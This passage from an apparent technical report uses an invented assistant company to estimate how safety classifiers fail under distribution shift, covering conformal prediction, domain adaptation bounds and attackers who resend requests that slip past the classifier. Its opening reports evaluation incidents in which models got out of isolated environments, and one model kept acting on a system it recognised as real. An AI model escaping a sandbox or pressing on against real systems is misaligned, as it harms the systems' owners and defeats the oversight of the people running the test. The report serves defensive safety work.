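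Anthropic found the incidents in July, when it reviewed 141,006 past runs. They involved six runs, the earliest from April. Isolation may have been missing in more runs than that, because an open connection causes no incident if the model never uses it. An environment can therefore violate a safety measure's assumptions for months while every result looks normal.

The false assumption also weakened other defences. Anthropic had switched off the classifiers and monitoring that normally guard its models, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do unaided. The instructions also told the models they had no internet access, so they mistook real systems for part of the exercise. One model carried on after recognising that its target was real, and another stopped. Anthropic's follow-up, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), concluded that the company had largely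 relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed that models got out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. Checking the configuration would have caught Anthropic's problem but probably not OpenAI's, because OpenAI's isolation was in place but had a flaw. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sealed environment.

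### Testing the assumption before each run

For the invented assistant, the practical lesson is to treat each part of A as something to test, separately from the tests on requests. Before the service starts, software can run a few checks and refuse to launch if any of them fails:

| Assumption | Check | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The gate is the only way to reach a tool | Try to reach each tool from the assistant's server without the gate; every attempt should fail | Head of infrastructure |
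| The gate and the program that runs tools read calls alike | Send badly formed calls; both should reject them | Developer of the gate |
| Each tool has only the functions it had at launch | Compare its version and list of functions with the launch record | Engineer in charge of that tool |
| No tool can send data outside the company | From a test account, try to invite an outside address | Head of security |

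If the test program is broken, its attempts will fail and a check like the first will pass even when the route is open. The company should also run the program from a machine that has access, to confirm that it reports an open route. A check at launch can't detect later changes, so long runs also need monitoring.

If engineers misconfigure one environment in 200, and a check catches 95% of those mistakes, about one environment in 4,000 still starts with a false assumption. Bad runs won't necessarily occur at that rate or be spread evenly over the year, because engineers often copy configurations, and a single missed mistake may affect every run that uses the copy.

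The last column of the table matters as much as the checks. On Ariane, partners at several contractual levels jointly decided which variables to leave unprotected, and the inquiry board later called for clear-cut authority and responsibility. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular left the connection open, and Anthropic has said it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. The company with the assistant should put a person's name in each row and give that person the power to stop a launch. The company has so far relied on the maker's documentation for the calendar, so whoever takes that row should start by trying to send an invitation to an outside address.

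## Calculating how far failures can rise when the mix of inputs changes

In the company's test, 10% of the harmful requests were long, and the classifier missed 2% overall. Suppose half of the harmful requests are long six months later. Nobody has changed the classifier or the usage policy, so this is covariate shift, and the old test data still limit how high the new miss rate can be. How tight that limit is depends on what the company knows about the change.

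Let P(x) be the share of harmful test requests that are x, and Q(x) the share of harmful requests in use that are x. As before, fail(x) is 1 if the classifier misses x and 0 if it doesn't. Then

old miss rate = Σ P(x) · fail(x)

new miss rate = Σ Q(x) · fail(x)

The same classifier gives the same request the same score, so fail(x) is identical in both lines.

### From a rough limit to the rate itself

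Suppose the company knows only how far apart the two mixes are. A common measure is the total variation distance, TV(P, Q), which adds up the gains of every input that has become more common. Long requests went from 10% to 50%, so TV is 0.4. Subtracting the old rate from the new one gives

new − old = Σ (Q(x) − P(x)) · fail(x) ≤ TV(P, Q)

because the sum is largest when the classifier misses everything that became more common and catches everything that became rarer. The new miss rate is therefore at most 2% + 40% = 42%.

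That bound is of little use because it allows for the possibility that 40% of harmful requests are now of a type that almost never appeared in the test and that the classifier always misses.

The company can do better if it knows how much more common each kind of request has become. The density ratio w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) is 5 for long requests (50% divided by 10%) and 5/9 for short ones (50% divided by 90%). If B is the largest ratio, then

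new = Σ w(x) · P(x) · fail(x) ≤ B · old

so the new miss rate is at most 5 × 2% = 10%. It would be exactly 10% if all 40 missed requests had been long. The classifier would then miss 20% of long requests, and long requests are now half the total.

The TV bound is sometimes tighter than the ratio bound. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives an example in which a small group grows from 0.05% of the old data to about 1% of the new. If the company's harmful requests changed in that way, B would be 21 and the ratio bound would be 42%, but TV would be only 0.01, which would limit the miss rate to 3%.

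Neither bound uses the fact that the company knows which requests the classifier missed. Counting each miss at its weight w(x) gives the new rate itself:

| Harmful requests | Share in test | Share in use | Weight | Misses in test | Weighted misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 90% | 50% | 5/9 | 18 | 10 |
| Long | 10% | 50% | 5 | 22 | 110 |
| All | 100% | 100% | | 40 | 120 |

The new miss rate is 120 in 2,000, or 6%. With two groups, the company could have calculated this by averaging 1% and 11%, but the weights also work when there are hundreds of groups or when the ratio varies smoothly.

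Sorting requests into short and long assumes that the requests within each group look as they did in the test. If x stood for the exact wording instead, the test and the traffic would have almost nothing in common, because nearly every request is a unique piece of text. TV would be close to 1, and most of the ratios would be zero or infinite. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) describes a case that avoids this problem. If only the distribution of some simple feature has changed, and inputs that share a value of the feature are distributed as before, the ratio for the whole input equals the ratio for the feature. The company is treating length as that feature. If the long requests in its test were mostly stories and the new ones are mostly contracts, the 11% may no longer apply.

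Many changes in wording, however, don't matter. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) note in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that a shift that looks very large in the raw inputs may barely change the distribution of scores, and only the scores affect how often the classifier misses.

### How much the old data are still worth

Reweighting is right on average, but it leans heavily on a few cases. Tibshirani and colleagues use a popular rule of thumb for the cost, the effective sample size:

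(Σ w)² / Σ w² = 2,000² / (1,800 · (5/9)² + 200 · 5²) = 720

By this rule the company's 2,000 requests are worth about as much as 720 fresh ones drawn from the new mix.

Even 720 overstates the precision here, because the formula doesn't account for which requests were missed. More than half of the misses are long requests, each of which now counts five times. Calculating the sampling error directly gives a 95% interval of roughly 3.8% to 8.2% around the estimate of 6%, about as wide as 460 fresh requests would give. Pournaderi proves that, in general, for the same set of ratios, the uncertainty is greatest when the failures occur where the ratios are largest. If the company tested another 800 long harmful requests and the miss rates stayed about the same, the interval would shrink to about one percentage point either side of the estimate.

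Reweighting can't account for failures that never turned up in the test. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a way to estimate how often language models fail when failures are rare. The method samples from a version of the model that fails more often, then uses the results to estimate the original model's failure rate. The paper reweights the sampled failures only as a cross-check, because a few failures can carry most of the weight and a sample of practical size may miss some kinds of failure entirely. A weighted tally also isn't a simple count of hits and misses, as *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes, so the usual confidence interval for a percentage doesn't apply to it. That paper's guarantee weakens as the largest permitted weight rises.

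Engineers often cap the weights for this reason. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate phone apps, weights each calibration case by how much more common its app has become, and keeps the weights between a minimum and a maximum. The paper doesn't claim that this restores the exact guarantee.

Capping the weights introduces a bias that can make the safety measure look better than it is. If the company capped its weights at 3, long requests would carry 37.5% of the total weight instead of 50%, and the estimated miss rate would fall from 6% to 4.75%. To be safe, the company would have to add back the total variation distance between the true mix and the capped one, which is 12.5 percentage points, so it would do better not to cap. In Pournaderi's small-group example, though, a cap of 1 cuts the largest weight from 21 to about 1 and requires adding only one percentage point.

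### Requests that the test never contained

The company's claim about its classifier covers only English, but the language detector that screens requests makes mistakes. Suppose that 5% of harmful requests now arrive in Welsh and get past it, while the other 95% are half short and half long as before. The density ratio for Welsh is infinite, because the test contained none, so the ratio bound gives no limit. The company can still split the sum. If u is the unknown miss rate on Welsh requests,

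new = 0.95 · 6% + 0.05 · u

and u can be anything from 0 to 100%. The overall miss rate therefore lies somewhere between 5.7% and 10.7%. (This leaves out the sampling error in the 6%.)

A small Welsh test would narrow that range, but another million English test requests wouldn't. If the classifier caught all 60 harmful Welsh requests in a test, the company could be 95% confident that the classifier misses fewer than 5% of such requests, and the top of the range would fall from 10.7% to about 5.9%. For the same effort, testing a missing group is usually much more useful than adding tests for a group that is already well covered.

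### The ratios are about harmful requests

P and Q describe only the harmful requests, and a company sees few of those. Out of a million requests to the invented assistant, about 1,000 are harmful. Measuring the length of all requests instead can give the wrong miss rate, because 99.9% of them are harmless. Suppose office workers start pasting in documents, and long requests go from 10% to 50% of the traffic while the lengths of harmful requests stay the same. Weights based on all the traffic would then give a miss rate of 6% when the true one was still 2%.

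The opposite mistake, assuming the miss rate is unchanged because the traffic looks the same, is more dangerous. Suppose 1,000 in every million requests are harmful, and the share of those that are long rises from 10% to 50%. That adds 400 long requests, or 0.04% of the traffic, which is too small to notice on a chart of request lengths, but the miss rate would triple.

Reviewers see the harmful requests that the classifier flags, but these are a biased sample. Out of 500 short and 500 long harmful requests, the classifier would catch 495 short ones and 445 long ones, so long requests would make up 47% of the confirmed cases rather than 50%. The company could correct for this by dividing each count by the catch rate from its test, but only if those rates still hold, which is part of what it wants to find out. Researchers have had trouble estimating such correction weights for safety classifiers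 already in use, and unlabelled traffic alone isn't enough to confirm that the right answers are unchanged.

Label shift leaves P and Q equal, so the miss rate stays at 2%. More generally, Angelopoulos and colleagues state that if a guarantee holds separately for each label, it still holds after any change in how common the labels are. To establish such a guarantee, the tester needs enough examples of every label.

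The share of flags that are correct does change. If π is the harmful share of all requests, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, then

share of flags that are correct = π(1 − m) / (π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f)

If only one request in 10,000 is harmful, the share of requests flagged by the company's classifier that are harmful falls from the 16% calculated earlier to about 2%. Reviewers would then open about 51 harmless requests for each harmful one, instead of five.

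### Choosing a threshold for the new mix

Instead of leaving the threshold where it was, the company could move it to bring the miss rate back to 2% under the new mix. Conformal prediction is a family of methods for choosing such a threshold with a guarantee that holds however good the underlying model is. The usual version assumes that old and new cases come from the same distribution. Tibshirani and colleagues extended it to covariate shift by weighting the old cases.

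They present it as a way to put a range around a numerical prediction so that the range contains the true value, say, 90% of the time. Adapted to the company's classifier, weighted conformal prediction works like this:

1. Collect calibration cases, which are harmful requests that nobody used to train the classifier. The 2,000 test requests will do.
2. Record the classifier's score for each one.
3. Give each one its density ratio as a weight, here 5/9 or 5. Give the new request its own weight too.
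4. Count the new request as a miss in advance. Then set the threshold as high as possible while all the misses together carry at most 2% of the total weight.

For a long new request, the total weight is 2,005, and 2% of that is 40.1. The new request accounts for 5, which leaves 35.1 for misses among the calibration cases. At the present threshold, those misses have a total weight of 120, so the company has to lower the threshold, for example until only 18 short requests and five long ones score below it. This will cause more false alarms, and the method doesn't limit how many.

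The guarantee is that the classifier will flag a new harmful request from the new mix with a probability of at least 98%. To see why, imagine shuffling the new request in with the calibration cases and forgetting which is which. The chance that item i is the new one is proportional to the probability of drawing xᵢ from Q and all the others from P:

Q(xᵢ) · Π P(xⱼ) over all j other than i = w(xᵢ) · Π P(xⱼ) over all j

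The product on the right is the same whichever item is the new one, so the chance that item i is the new one is w(xᵢ) divided by the sum of all the weights. The classifier misses the new request only if it is one of the items below the threshold, and those items have at most 2% of the total weight.

The proof requires that the ratios be correct up to a constant factor, that every new input lie within the support of the calibration data, and that the scores for a given input have the same distribution as before.

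Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aerofoils, each with five input variables. They aimed for ranges that would contain the true value 90% of the time and averaged the results over 5,000 random splits of the data. When they shifted the inputs, the ordinary method's ranges contained the true value 82.2% of the time. Weighting by the true ratios raised this to 90.8%.

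They also estimated the ratios by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it gives a probability p that an input is new, the ratio is proportional to p/(1 − p). This also worked well, at 91.0%. But one of the two models they used, a random forest, sometimes returned a probability of exactly 1, which gives an infinite weight, so they kept its probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99. The ratios are also far easier to estimate for five numerical variables, as here, than for text.

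### How much data the guarantee takes

The 98% is an average over all the calibration sets the company might have collected, but the company has only one. Pournaderi found that the plain weighted threshold falls short of its target for about half of these sets. To be 95% sure of meeting the target, the company has to aim higher, by a margin that depends on the ratios and the amount of data.

With a largest ratio of 4 and a 5% error target, a basic inequality requires at least 9,600 calibration cases to give a usable threshold. A sharper inequality requires 1,100. Below its minimum, each inequality can certify only a threshold that flags everything.

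The company's position is worse, because its ratio is 5 and its target is 2%. Under one of Pournaderi's sharper formulas, 2,000 requests are just enough, but only if the company sets the threshold as if aiming for a miss rate of about 0.26%. The misses among its calibration cases could then weigh at most about 5 in total, the weight of one long request. The classifier currently misses 22 long requests, so the lower threshold might cause too many false alarms. Collecting more long requests or accepting a higher miss rate looks more sensible.

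Estimating the ratios can make this even harder. In one of Pournaderi's simulations, again with five inputs, the true ratio never exceeded about 4. A flexible estimate made from 1,000 old and 1,000 new inputs reached 36, too large for a useful certificate. Logistic regression, a simpler model that happened to have the right form for this shift, did much better.

### When support is poor

A kind of input, such as requests in Welsh, is more often very rare in a test than missing entirely, so its ratio is huge but finite. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) shows how a few calibration cases can then carry nearly all the weight, which makes the effective sample size shrink sharply.

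Their method, kernel mean matching, finds weights below a fixed cap that make the old inputs resemble the new ones on average across a large family of features, without estimating the ratios directly. A selective version also chooses which new cases to leave out. In the experiments it kept half of the new cases, and the coverage claim applies only to those.

They tested this on five sets of drug-like molecules, training each model on molecules close to the centre of the set and applying it to the 15% farthest away. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the coverage they aimed for and the coverage they got:

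| Data set | No correction | Weights from logistic regression | Kernel mean matching | Selective version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMES | 16.6 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Tox21 | 40.9 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| BBB-Martins | 42.4 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| hERG | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| HIV | 18.5 | 29.7 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

On the HIV data, weights from logistic regression gave worse results than no correction. The selective version did best throughout, partly because it sets aside the cases that the old data cover least well. It was still off by 21 points on BBB-Martins, a dataset on whether molecules pass from the blood into the brain. Laghuvarapu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown the method works outside small molecules.

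A chemist who can choose which compounds to test next can reasonably leave out half the cases, but somebody has to review or refuse every request that a safeguard can't classify confidently.

### When only the size of the shift is known

Often the company won't know which requests will become more common, but may be willing to assume that the mix won't move very far. A distributionally robust bound gives the worst miss rate over every mix within a stated distance of the test mix. The total variation and ratio bounds can both serve in this way. A useful third measure is the chi-squared divergence, χ² = Σ P(x) · (w(x) − 1)², which is large when the weights are very uneven. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

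new − old = Σ P(x) · (w(x) − 1) · (fail(x) − old) ≤ √(χ² · old · (1 − old))

For the shift from 10% to 50% long requests, χ² is 1.78, and the miss rate can rise by at most 18.7 points. The same change in the mix therefore leads to very different conclusions:

| What the company knows | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Total variation distance is 0.4 | At most 42% |
| Chi-squared divergence is 1.78 | At most 20.7% |
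| No ratio is above 5 | At most 10% |
| Every ratio, and which requests the classifier missed | About 6% |

All these bounds depend on a distance that somebody has to supply, because the old test data contain no information about it. It may be more useful to ask how large a shift the company could tolerate. It has said that it can accept 30 misses a month out of 1,000 harmful requests, which is a miss rate of 3%. If it knows nothing about the kind of shift, it can tolerate a total variation distance of only 0.01, or a largest ratio of 1.5. If it assumes that only length will change, it can tolerate a much larger shift, with long requests doubling from 10% to 20% of harmful requests before the miss rate reaches 3%. Reviewers can also monitor the share of long requests.

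The company could instead build the margin into the threshold beforehand. To keep errors below 5%, it might calibrate for 5% minus the largest total variation distance it expects, or for 5% divided by the largest ratio. Pournaderi tried both on prediction ranges. Dividing by the ratio made the ranges 1.7 to 2.3 times as wide as those from the plain weighted method. Subtracting the distance often worked well for small shifts, but it is impossible once the distance exceeds the target.

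### People who repeat what works

None of these calculations gives a useful limit under adaptive shift. Suppose someone finds a request that the classifier misses and sends it repeatedly. Q then puts all its weight on that request, so the miss rate on this person's requests is 100%. The request's density ratio is 2,000 if it was among the 2,000 in the test and infinite if it wasn't, and the total variation distance is almost exactly 1. Every bound above then allows a miss rate of 100%. A robust bound for smaller shifts doesn't apply, because nothing keeps this person's requests within the assumed distance.

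This is a practical problem because new jailbreaks keep appearing, and a small number of people can cause it. If 1% of harmful requests are copies of one that the classifier is known to miss, and the rest follow the test mix, the overall miss rate is 0.99 × 2% + 1%, or 2.98%, which uses up the company's entire margin.

The average miss rate still gives a rough idea of how much effort it takes to get past the classifier. Someone who picked harmful requests at random from the test mix would need about 50 attempts to get one past a classifier that misses 2%, and about 500 if it missed 0.2%. But people who want to get past a safeguard don't pick at random, and they can share what they find. The company has to measure directly how much effort these people need, or rely on rules such as the tool allowlist.

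## What unlabelled data from the new setting can certify

Suppose the company starts selling its assistant to garden centres, whose customers ask about pesticides and fertiliser. After a week it has 10,000 new requests. The classifier flagged 100 of them, but nobody has checked which requests are harmful. The company wants to work out the new miss rate from these requests and its old test.

### Two worlds with the same data

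If the 100 flagged requests are harmful and the other 9,900 are harmless, the classifier's miss rate is zero. But if 50 of the requests it passed are also harmful, it missed 50 of 150 harmful requests, or a third.

None of the new requests appeared in the old test, so both worlds are consistent with every label the company has. A method that uses only the old labelled requests and the new unlabelled ones receives the same data in both worlds, so it has to give the same answer, which will be wrong by at least 16 percentage points in one of them. More unlabelled requests wouldn't help, because they would also look the same in both worlds. The company needs an assumption about how the new right answers relate to the old ones.

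Covariate shift is the assumption that each input keeps its right answer in the new setting. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) point out in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that when there are far more possible inputs than samples, the same input is unlikely to appear in both the old data and the new. If no input appears in both, any labels on the new data are consistent with covariate shift. The company's earlier calculation for long requests avoided this problem only by also assuming that new long requests resemble old ones.

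### The domain adaptation bound

Domain adaptation means training a model in one setting for use in another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a limit on the error in the new setting:

new error ≤ old error + ½ · divergence + λ

Error here means the share of all requests the classifier gets wrong, counting misses and false alarms together. The classifier's error in the old setting, which the company can measure, is about 0.5%.

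The **divergence** measures how much the inputs have changed, using the disagreements between classifiers in a given class. It is twice the largest change, from old requests to new ones, in how often any two of these classifiers disagree. For example, if each classifier in the class flags every request above some length, two of them disagree only about requests between their cut-offs. Half the divergence is then the largest change in the share of requests in any band of lengths. If long requests go from 10% to 50% of traffic, half the divergence is at least 0.4. If people write about new subjects but the distribution of lengths stays the same, the divergence is zero, because these classifiers depend only on length.

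**λ**, the best joint error, is the lowest sum of error rates in the old and new settings that any single classifier in the class can achieve.

The proof is short. Call that best joint classifier h*.

1. When the company's classifier is wrong about a new request, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. The new error is therefore at most h*'s new error plus their rate of disagreement on new requests.
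2. That disagreement is at most their disagreement on old requests plus half the divergence.
3. On old requests they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so that disagreement is at most the old error plus h*'s old error.

Adding these up gives the bound, where λ is the sum of h*'s two errors. Unlabelled data help only with step 2, because checking whether two classifiers disagree doesn't require labels.

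As with density ratios, engineers can estimate a divergence by training another classifier to tell old requests from new ones. If the best possible classifier gets 30% of each wrong, the divergence is 2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8, which adds 40 points to the bound. If it does no better than a coin toss, the divergence is zero. However, training may not find the best classifier, in which case the estimate is too low. A certificate needs an upper limit on the divergence, and Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues describe computing one as intractable even for linear classifiers.

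The full bound also includes a margin for sampling error. For a linear classifier with 1,600 word features, like theirs, reducing that margin to 10 points takes nearly 100 million unlabelled requests from each setting. At a million requests a month, the company would need more than eight years to collect that many from the new setting.

### Why λ needs new labels

Part of λ is an error rate on new requests, so measuring it requires labels for those requests. A company with enough such labels could measure its classifier's error directly.

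λ is large when the same request has different right answers in the two settings. If 5% of requests in both ask in the same words how to mix a strong pesticide, which the company forbids for the public but allows for garden centres, λ is at least 5% for classifiers that read only the text. Later research hasn't removed the difficulty. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, summarise 24 groups of error bounds and mark 16 of them as containing a term that nobody can estimate.

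Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues tested their theory on Amazon reviews. They trained classifiers to tell positive from negative reviews of one kind of product, then applied them to reviews of clothes. They treated λ as negligible because a classifier that gave weight to positive and negative words would probably work for any product. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance from clothes was already above one half, so the bound gave no useful estimate of the error. But classifiers trained on more distant products did have higher error rates on clothes. A company entering several new markets could use such distances to decide which one to label first.

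The bound has another weakness for the company's classifier because it limits only total error. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a classifier that never flags anything misses every harmful request, yet its total error is only 0.1%, lower than the company's 0.5%. Applying the bound to harmful requests alone would solve this, but the company would first have to know which new requests are harmful.

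### What no method can guarantee

The bound is loose, but Ben-David, Luu and colleagues prove that a cleverer method can't remove the need for either term. Without labels from the new setting, no method can guarantee a good classifier there by assuming only covariate shift and a small divergence, or only covariate shift and a small λ.

One of their constructions, put in terms of requests, shows what can go wrong when the divergence is small. The old requests are all harmless and have an odd number of words, from 1 to 1,999. The new requests are all harmful and have an even number, from 2 to 2,000. Within each set, every length is equally common. The class again consists of cut-offs on length.

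Covariate shift holds because one setting has only odd lengths and the other only even, so no length occurs in both. The divergence is tiny because any band of lengths contains almost equal numbers of odd and even values. Yet a classifier that flags nothing is right about every old request and wrong about every new one. The problem is that λ, the lowest error any single cut-off can achieve when its error rates in the two settings are added together, is nearly 100%, because no cut-off can separate odd from even.

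A small λ doesn't help when the new inputs lie outside the range of the old ones. Suppose all the old requests are in English and all the new ones are in Welsh. The class contains two classifiers that handle English correctly, one that flags every Welsh request and one that flags none. The first makes no errors in either setting if all the Welsh requests are harmful, and the second makes none if they are all harmless. λ is zero in both cases, but the old data can't show which classifier to use.

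Ben-David, Luu and colleagues also show that reweighting old data to resemble the new inputs before training can greatly improve the result on one task and badly damage it on another, even though the two tasks look identical in the available data.

Ben-David and Urner find in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the number of samples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also describe settings in which most of those samples can be unlabelled, so unlabelled data have provable value.

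All these results concern the worst case. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues accept that domain adaptation clearly works in practice, and they would like assumptions that an expert in the field could judge. Someone who knows garden centres can probably say whether a question about pesticides means the same thing there as elsewhere, which can't be calculated from the unlabelled requests.

### Algorithms that may refuse

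An algorithm can offer a stronger guarantee if it is free to give no answer. In Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, the algorithm receives labelled old data and unlabelled new data. It then either refuses or accepts and returns a classifier. It has to meet two requirements, each with high probability:

- **Soundness:** if it accepts, the classifier's error on the new data is at most ε, a limit chosen in advance.
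- **Completeness:** if the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones, it accepts.

Neither requirement is much use alone, because an algorithm could be sound by always refusing or complete by always accepting. Even so, completeness is a weak requirement, since it allows the algorithm to refuse after any shift, including a harmless one.

To illustrate one of their methods in two dimensions, suppose the old inputs are points scattered evenly in every direction around a centre, and a straight line through the centre separates harmful from harmless. The old labels fix the angle of that line to within one degree either way. The lines that are still possible disagree only inside two thin wedges, which together contain about 1.1% of the old points. The algorithm counts the new points in the wedges. If 0.5% of them fall there, at most 0.5% of the new points can be misclassified, wherever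 the others lie. If 30% fall there, the algorithm does not certify the classifier.

This works because of the assumption that one line gives the right answers in both settings, which makes λ zero. Without that assumption, the certified error becomes a multiple of λ plus ε, and λ is unknown. Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence on λ.

Another of their methods compares averages of the inputs, of their squares and of products of several inputs, and refuses if these differ too much between old and new. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extend the approach to neural networks that predict a number. Neither paper restricts how the new inputs are distributed, but both restrict the old ones:

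| What the algorithm learns | Old inputs | Running time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linear boundary through the centre | Log-concave (a family that includes the bell curve), equal spread in all directions | Polynomial in d/ε | Klivans and colleagues |
| Any linear boundary, with no labelling errors | Bell-shaped | d^O(log 1/ε) | Klivans and colleagues |
| A decision tree of size s | Independent coin flips | d^O(log(s/ε)) | Klivans and colleagues |
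| A network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units | Bounded, with a limit on the influence of rare extreme values | Polynomial in d, M and 1/ε | Chandrasekaran and colleagues |
| A network with t layers and more general units | As above | Polynomial in d and M, times 2^Õ(k√k · 2^(t−1)/ε) | Chandrasekaran and colleagues |

Here d is the number of input features, M is a limit on the size of the labels, and k is the number of units in the first hidden layer.

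Deployed guard models are much more complex than the classifiers in this table. They are usually language models with dozens of layers, and in the last row the exponent doubles with each layer. Even with two layers, one unit and an ε of 1%, the running time is around 2 to the power of 200, ignoring constants. The algorithms also train their own classifier, so they don't certify one the company already has.

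The nearest match is the last step of a guard classifier, which draws a linear boundary through the model's activations. The company could retrain that step with one of these algorithms, but it would have to assume that the old activations have one of the listed distributions and that a single boundary works in both settings. To certify at most 30 misses in a million requests by bounding the total error, it would also need an ε of 0.00003.

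### Estimates of accuracy without labels

Practical methods aim to estimate the new error well, without a guarantee. Average thresholded confidence, which Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses the classifier's confidence. Suppose the classifier got 50 of 10,000 old requests wrong. The company finds the confidence level below which exactly 50 old requests fall, say 0.8. If 120 of the 10,000 new requests fall below 0.8, the estimated new error is 1.2%.

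Estimating a classifier's error from its confidence, without labels, relies on the assumption that the share of low-confidence cases will keep matching the share of wrong ones. If the classifier confidently passes harmful requests in Welsh, that assumption no longer holds, and the estimated error may even fall.

Many commercial safeguards give only a verdict, without a confidence score, and privacy rules may forbid staff from reading users' requests. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) presents a method designed at Microsoft for this situation. A separate correctness model takes the request and the guard model's verdict and predicts whether the verdict is right. It is trained on labelled public data, so nobody has to read the new requests.

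They used 13 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary requests, with at most 6,000 examples from each. They held out each dataset in turn and built the correctness model from the other 12. One version gave GPT-5.4 instructions and ten examples. Another fine-tuned smaller language models, of which Phi-4 did best. The versions that needed the least compute trained a small network on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text, or on noisy binary fingerprints of those embeddings. The fingerprints are for cases where even software isn't allowed to see the request.

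The table gives the percentage of verdicts that each version judged correctly, averaged over the held-out datasets. Trusting every verdict is the baseline, and the GPT-5.4 column shows the best of three ways of prompting it:

| Guard model | Trust every verdict | GPT-5.4 | Phi-4 | Embeddings | Fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58 | 84 | 73 | 73 | 59 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68 | 79 | 76 | 71 | 67 |
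| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69 | 83 | 76 | 70 | 72 |

The gains varied widely between datasets. For Granite Guardian, two of the three ways of prompting GPT-5.4 improved on the baseline for 11 of the 13 datasets. The exceptions were llmail, which comes from a challenge in adaptive prompt injection, and OpenOrca, a set of ordinary requests. OpenOrca may have left little room for improvement, since a guard model that seldom flags anything is usually right about harmless requests. The result on llmail is more worrying, because deployed safeguards face such attacks. For Qwen3Guard, the most accurate way of prompting GPT-5.4 helped on only six datasets.

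These guard models were wrong about 31% to 42% of the time, whereas the company's classifier makes only about 5,000 errors per million requests. If a correctness model flagged 10% of the classifier's correct verdicts as wrong, which is roughly what the averages for GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard imply, it would raise almost 100,000 false alarms per million requests.

CorrectGuard has no labels from the new setting, so it relies on the assumption that verdicts go wrong there for reasons the correctness model learned to detect in other settings. GPT-5.4's standard for what is harmful may also differ from the garden centres' policy. The held-out datasets are public, so GPT-5.4 may have been trained on some of them, which would make them less new than they appear.

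The correctness models are better at ranking verdicts than at estimating how many are right. Among the versions that give a probability, even the best had a confidence that differed from the share of correct verdicts by about 21 percentage points on average. If a deployer kept only the most trusted verdicts and accepted a 10% error rate among them, the best correctness model for each guard model would let them keep between 24% and 36% of all verdicts. Choosing the cut-off for that error rate requires labels, though, and Faulkner and colleagues advise against reading the probabilities as estimates of accuracy in production.

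### Using the ranking to find misses

A ranking is still useful if the company can label a few requests. Its reviewers can read about 100 more passed requests a day, or roughly 3,000 a month. If they chose these at random and found nothing harmful, the company could be 95% confident only that there are fewer than about 1,000 misses per million requests. To lower that bound to 30 per million, they would have to read about 100,000 requests, which would take almost three years.

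Suppose they read the 3,000 most suspicious requests instead and find 60 harmful ones. The company then knows it has exceeded its limit of 30 misses a month, however poor the ranking is. If they find none, the misses may be further down the list.

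## Choosing a learned safeguard that relies on stable signals

So far the company has tried to estimate how often its existing classifier will fail. It could also train a classifier that is less likely to fail when requests change. Such a classifier would rely on signals that indicate harm equally well everywhere, and ignore those that were only correlated with harm in the training data.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a neural network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most of its cow photographs show green pasture and most of its camel photographs show desert, so it can do well by classifying the landscape. It then fails on cows on a beach. Safety classifiers can make the same mistake. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) cites earlier work on probes that scored above 98% on data like their training data. The probes had learned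 trigger words and phrasing patterns, and they did badly on other data.

### Comparing several sources of data

Suppose the company collects requests from two sources, a hacking forum and its own customers, and half of the requests from each are harmful. It checks how often two features go with harm:

| Feature of the request | Harmful share, forum | Harmful share, customers |
|---|---|---|
| Asks how to break into a system without permission | 95% | 95% |
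| Mentions a known software vulnerability | 90% | 60% |

If the company pools equal numbers of vulnerability questions from the two sources, 75% of them are harmful, so a classifier trained to minimise errors will probably give that feature some weight. This would cause false alarms at a firm whose security staff ask such questions all day. The difference between 90% and 60% is a sign that the feature is unstable, but the company can see this difference only if it keeps the sources separate. As Arjovsky and colleagues point out, the usual practice of shuffling all the data together destroys this information.

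Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turn the comparison into a statistical method. They call each source an environment. A set of features S gives an invariant prediction if

P(Y | features in S) is the same in every environment

where Y is the right answer. If S consists of all the direct causes of Y and nothing else, this holds however much the environments change the other variables, as long as they don't interfere with Y itself. The method tests every possible set, keeps those for which the data don't contradict invariance, and selects only the features that all the surviving sets share. With high probability, every selected feature is a real direct cause. Nobody has to know what changed between the environments.

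The environments have to differ in the right way. Two random halves of one dataset are useless because they have the same distribution, so an unstable feature predicts equally well in both. Splitting the data by an arbitrary variable can create new correlations. The method also fails if the correct answers differ between environments, for example because garden centres and the public have separate rules on pesticides.

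### Training a network to find stable signals

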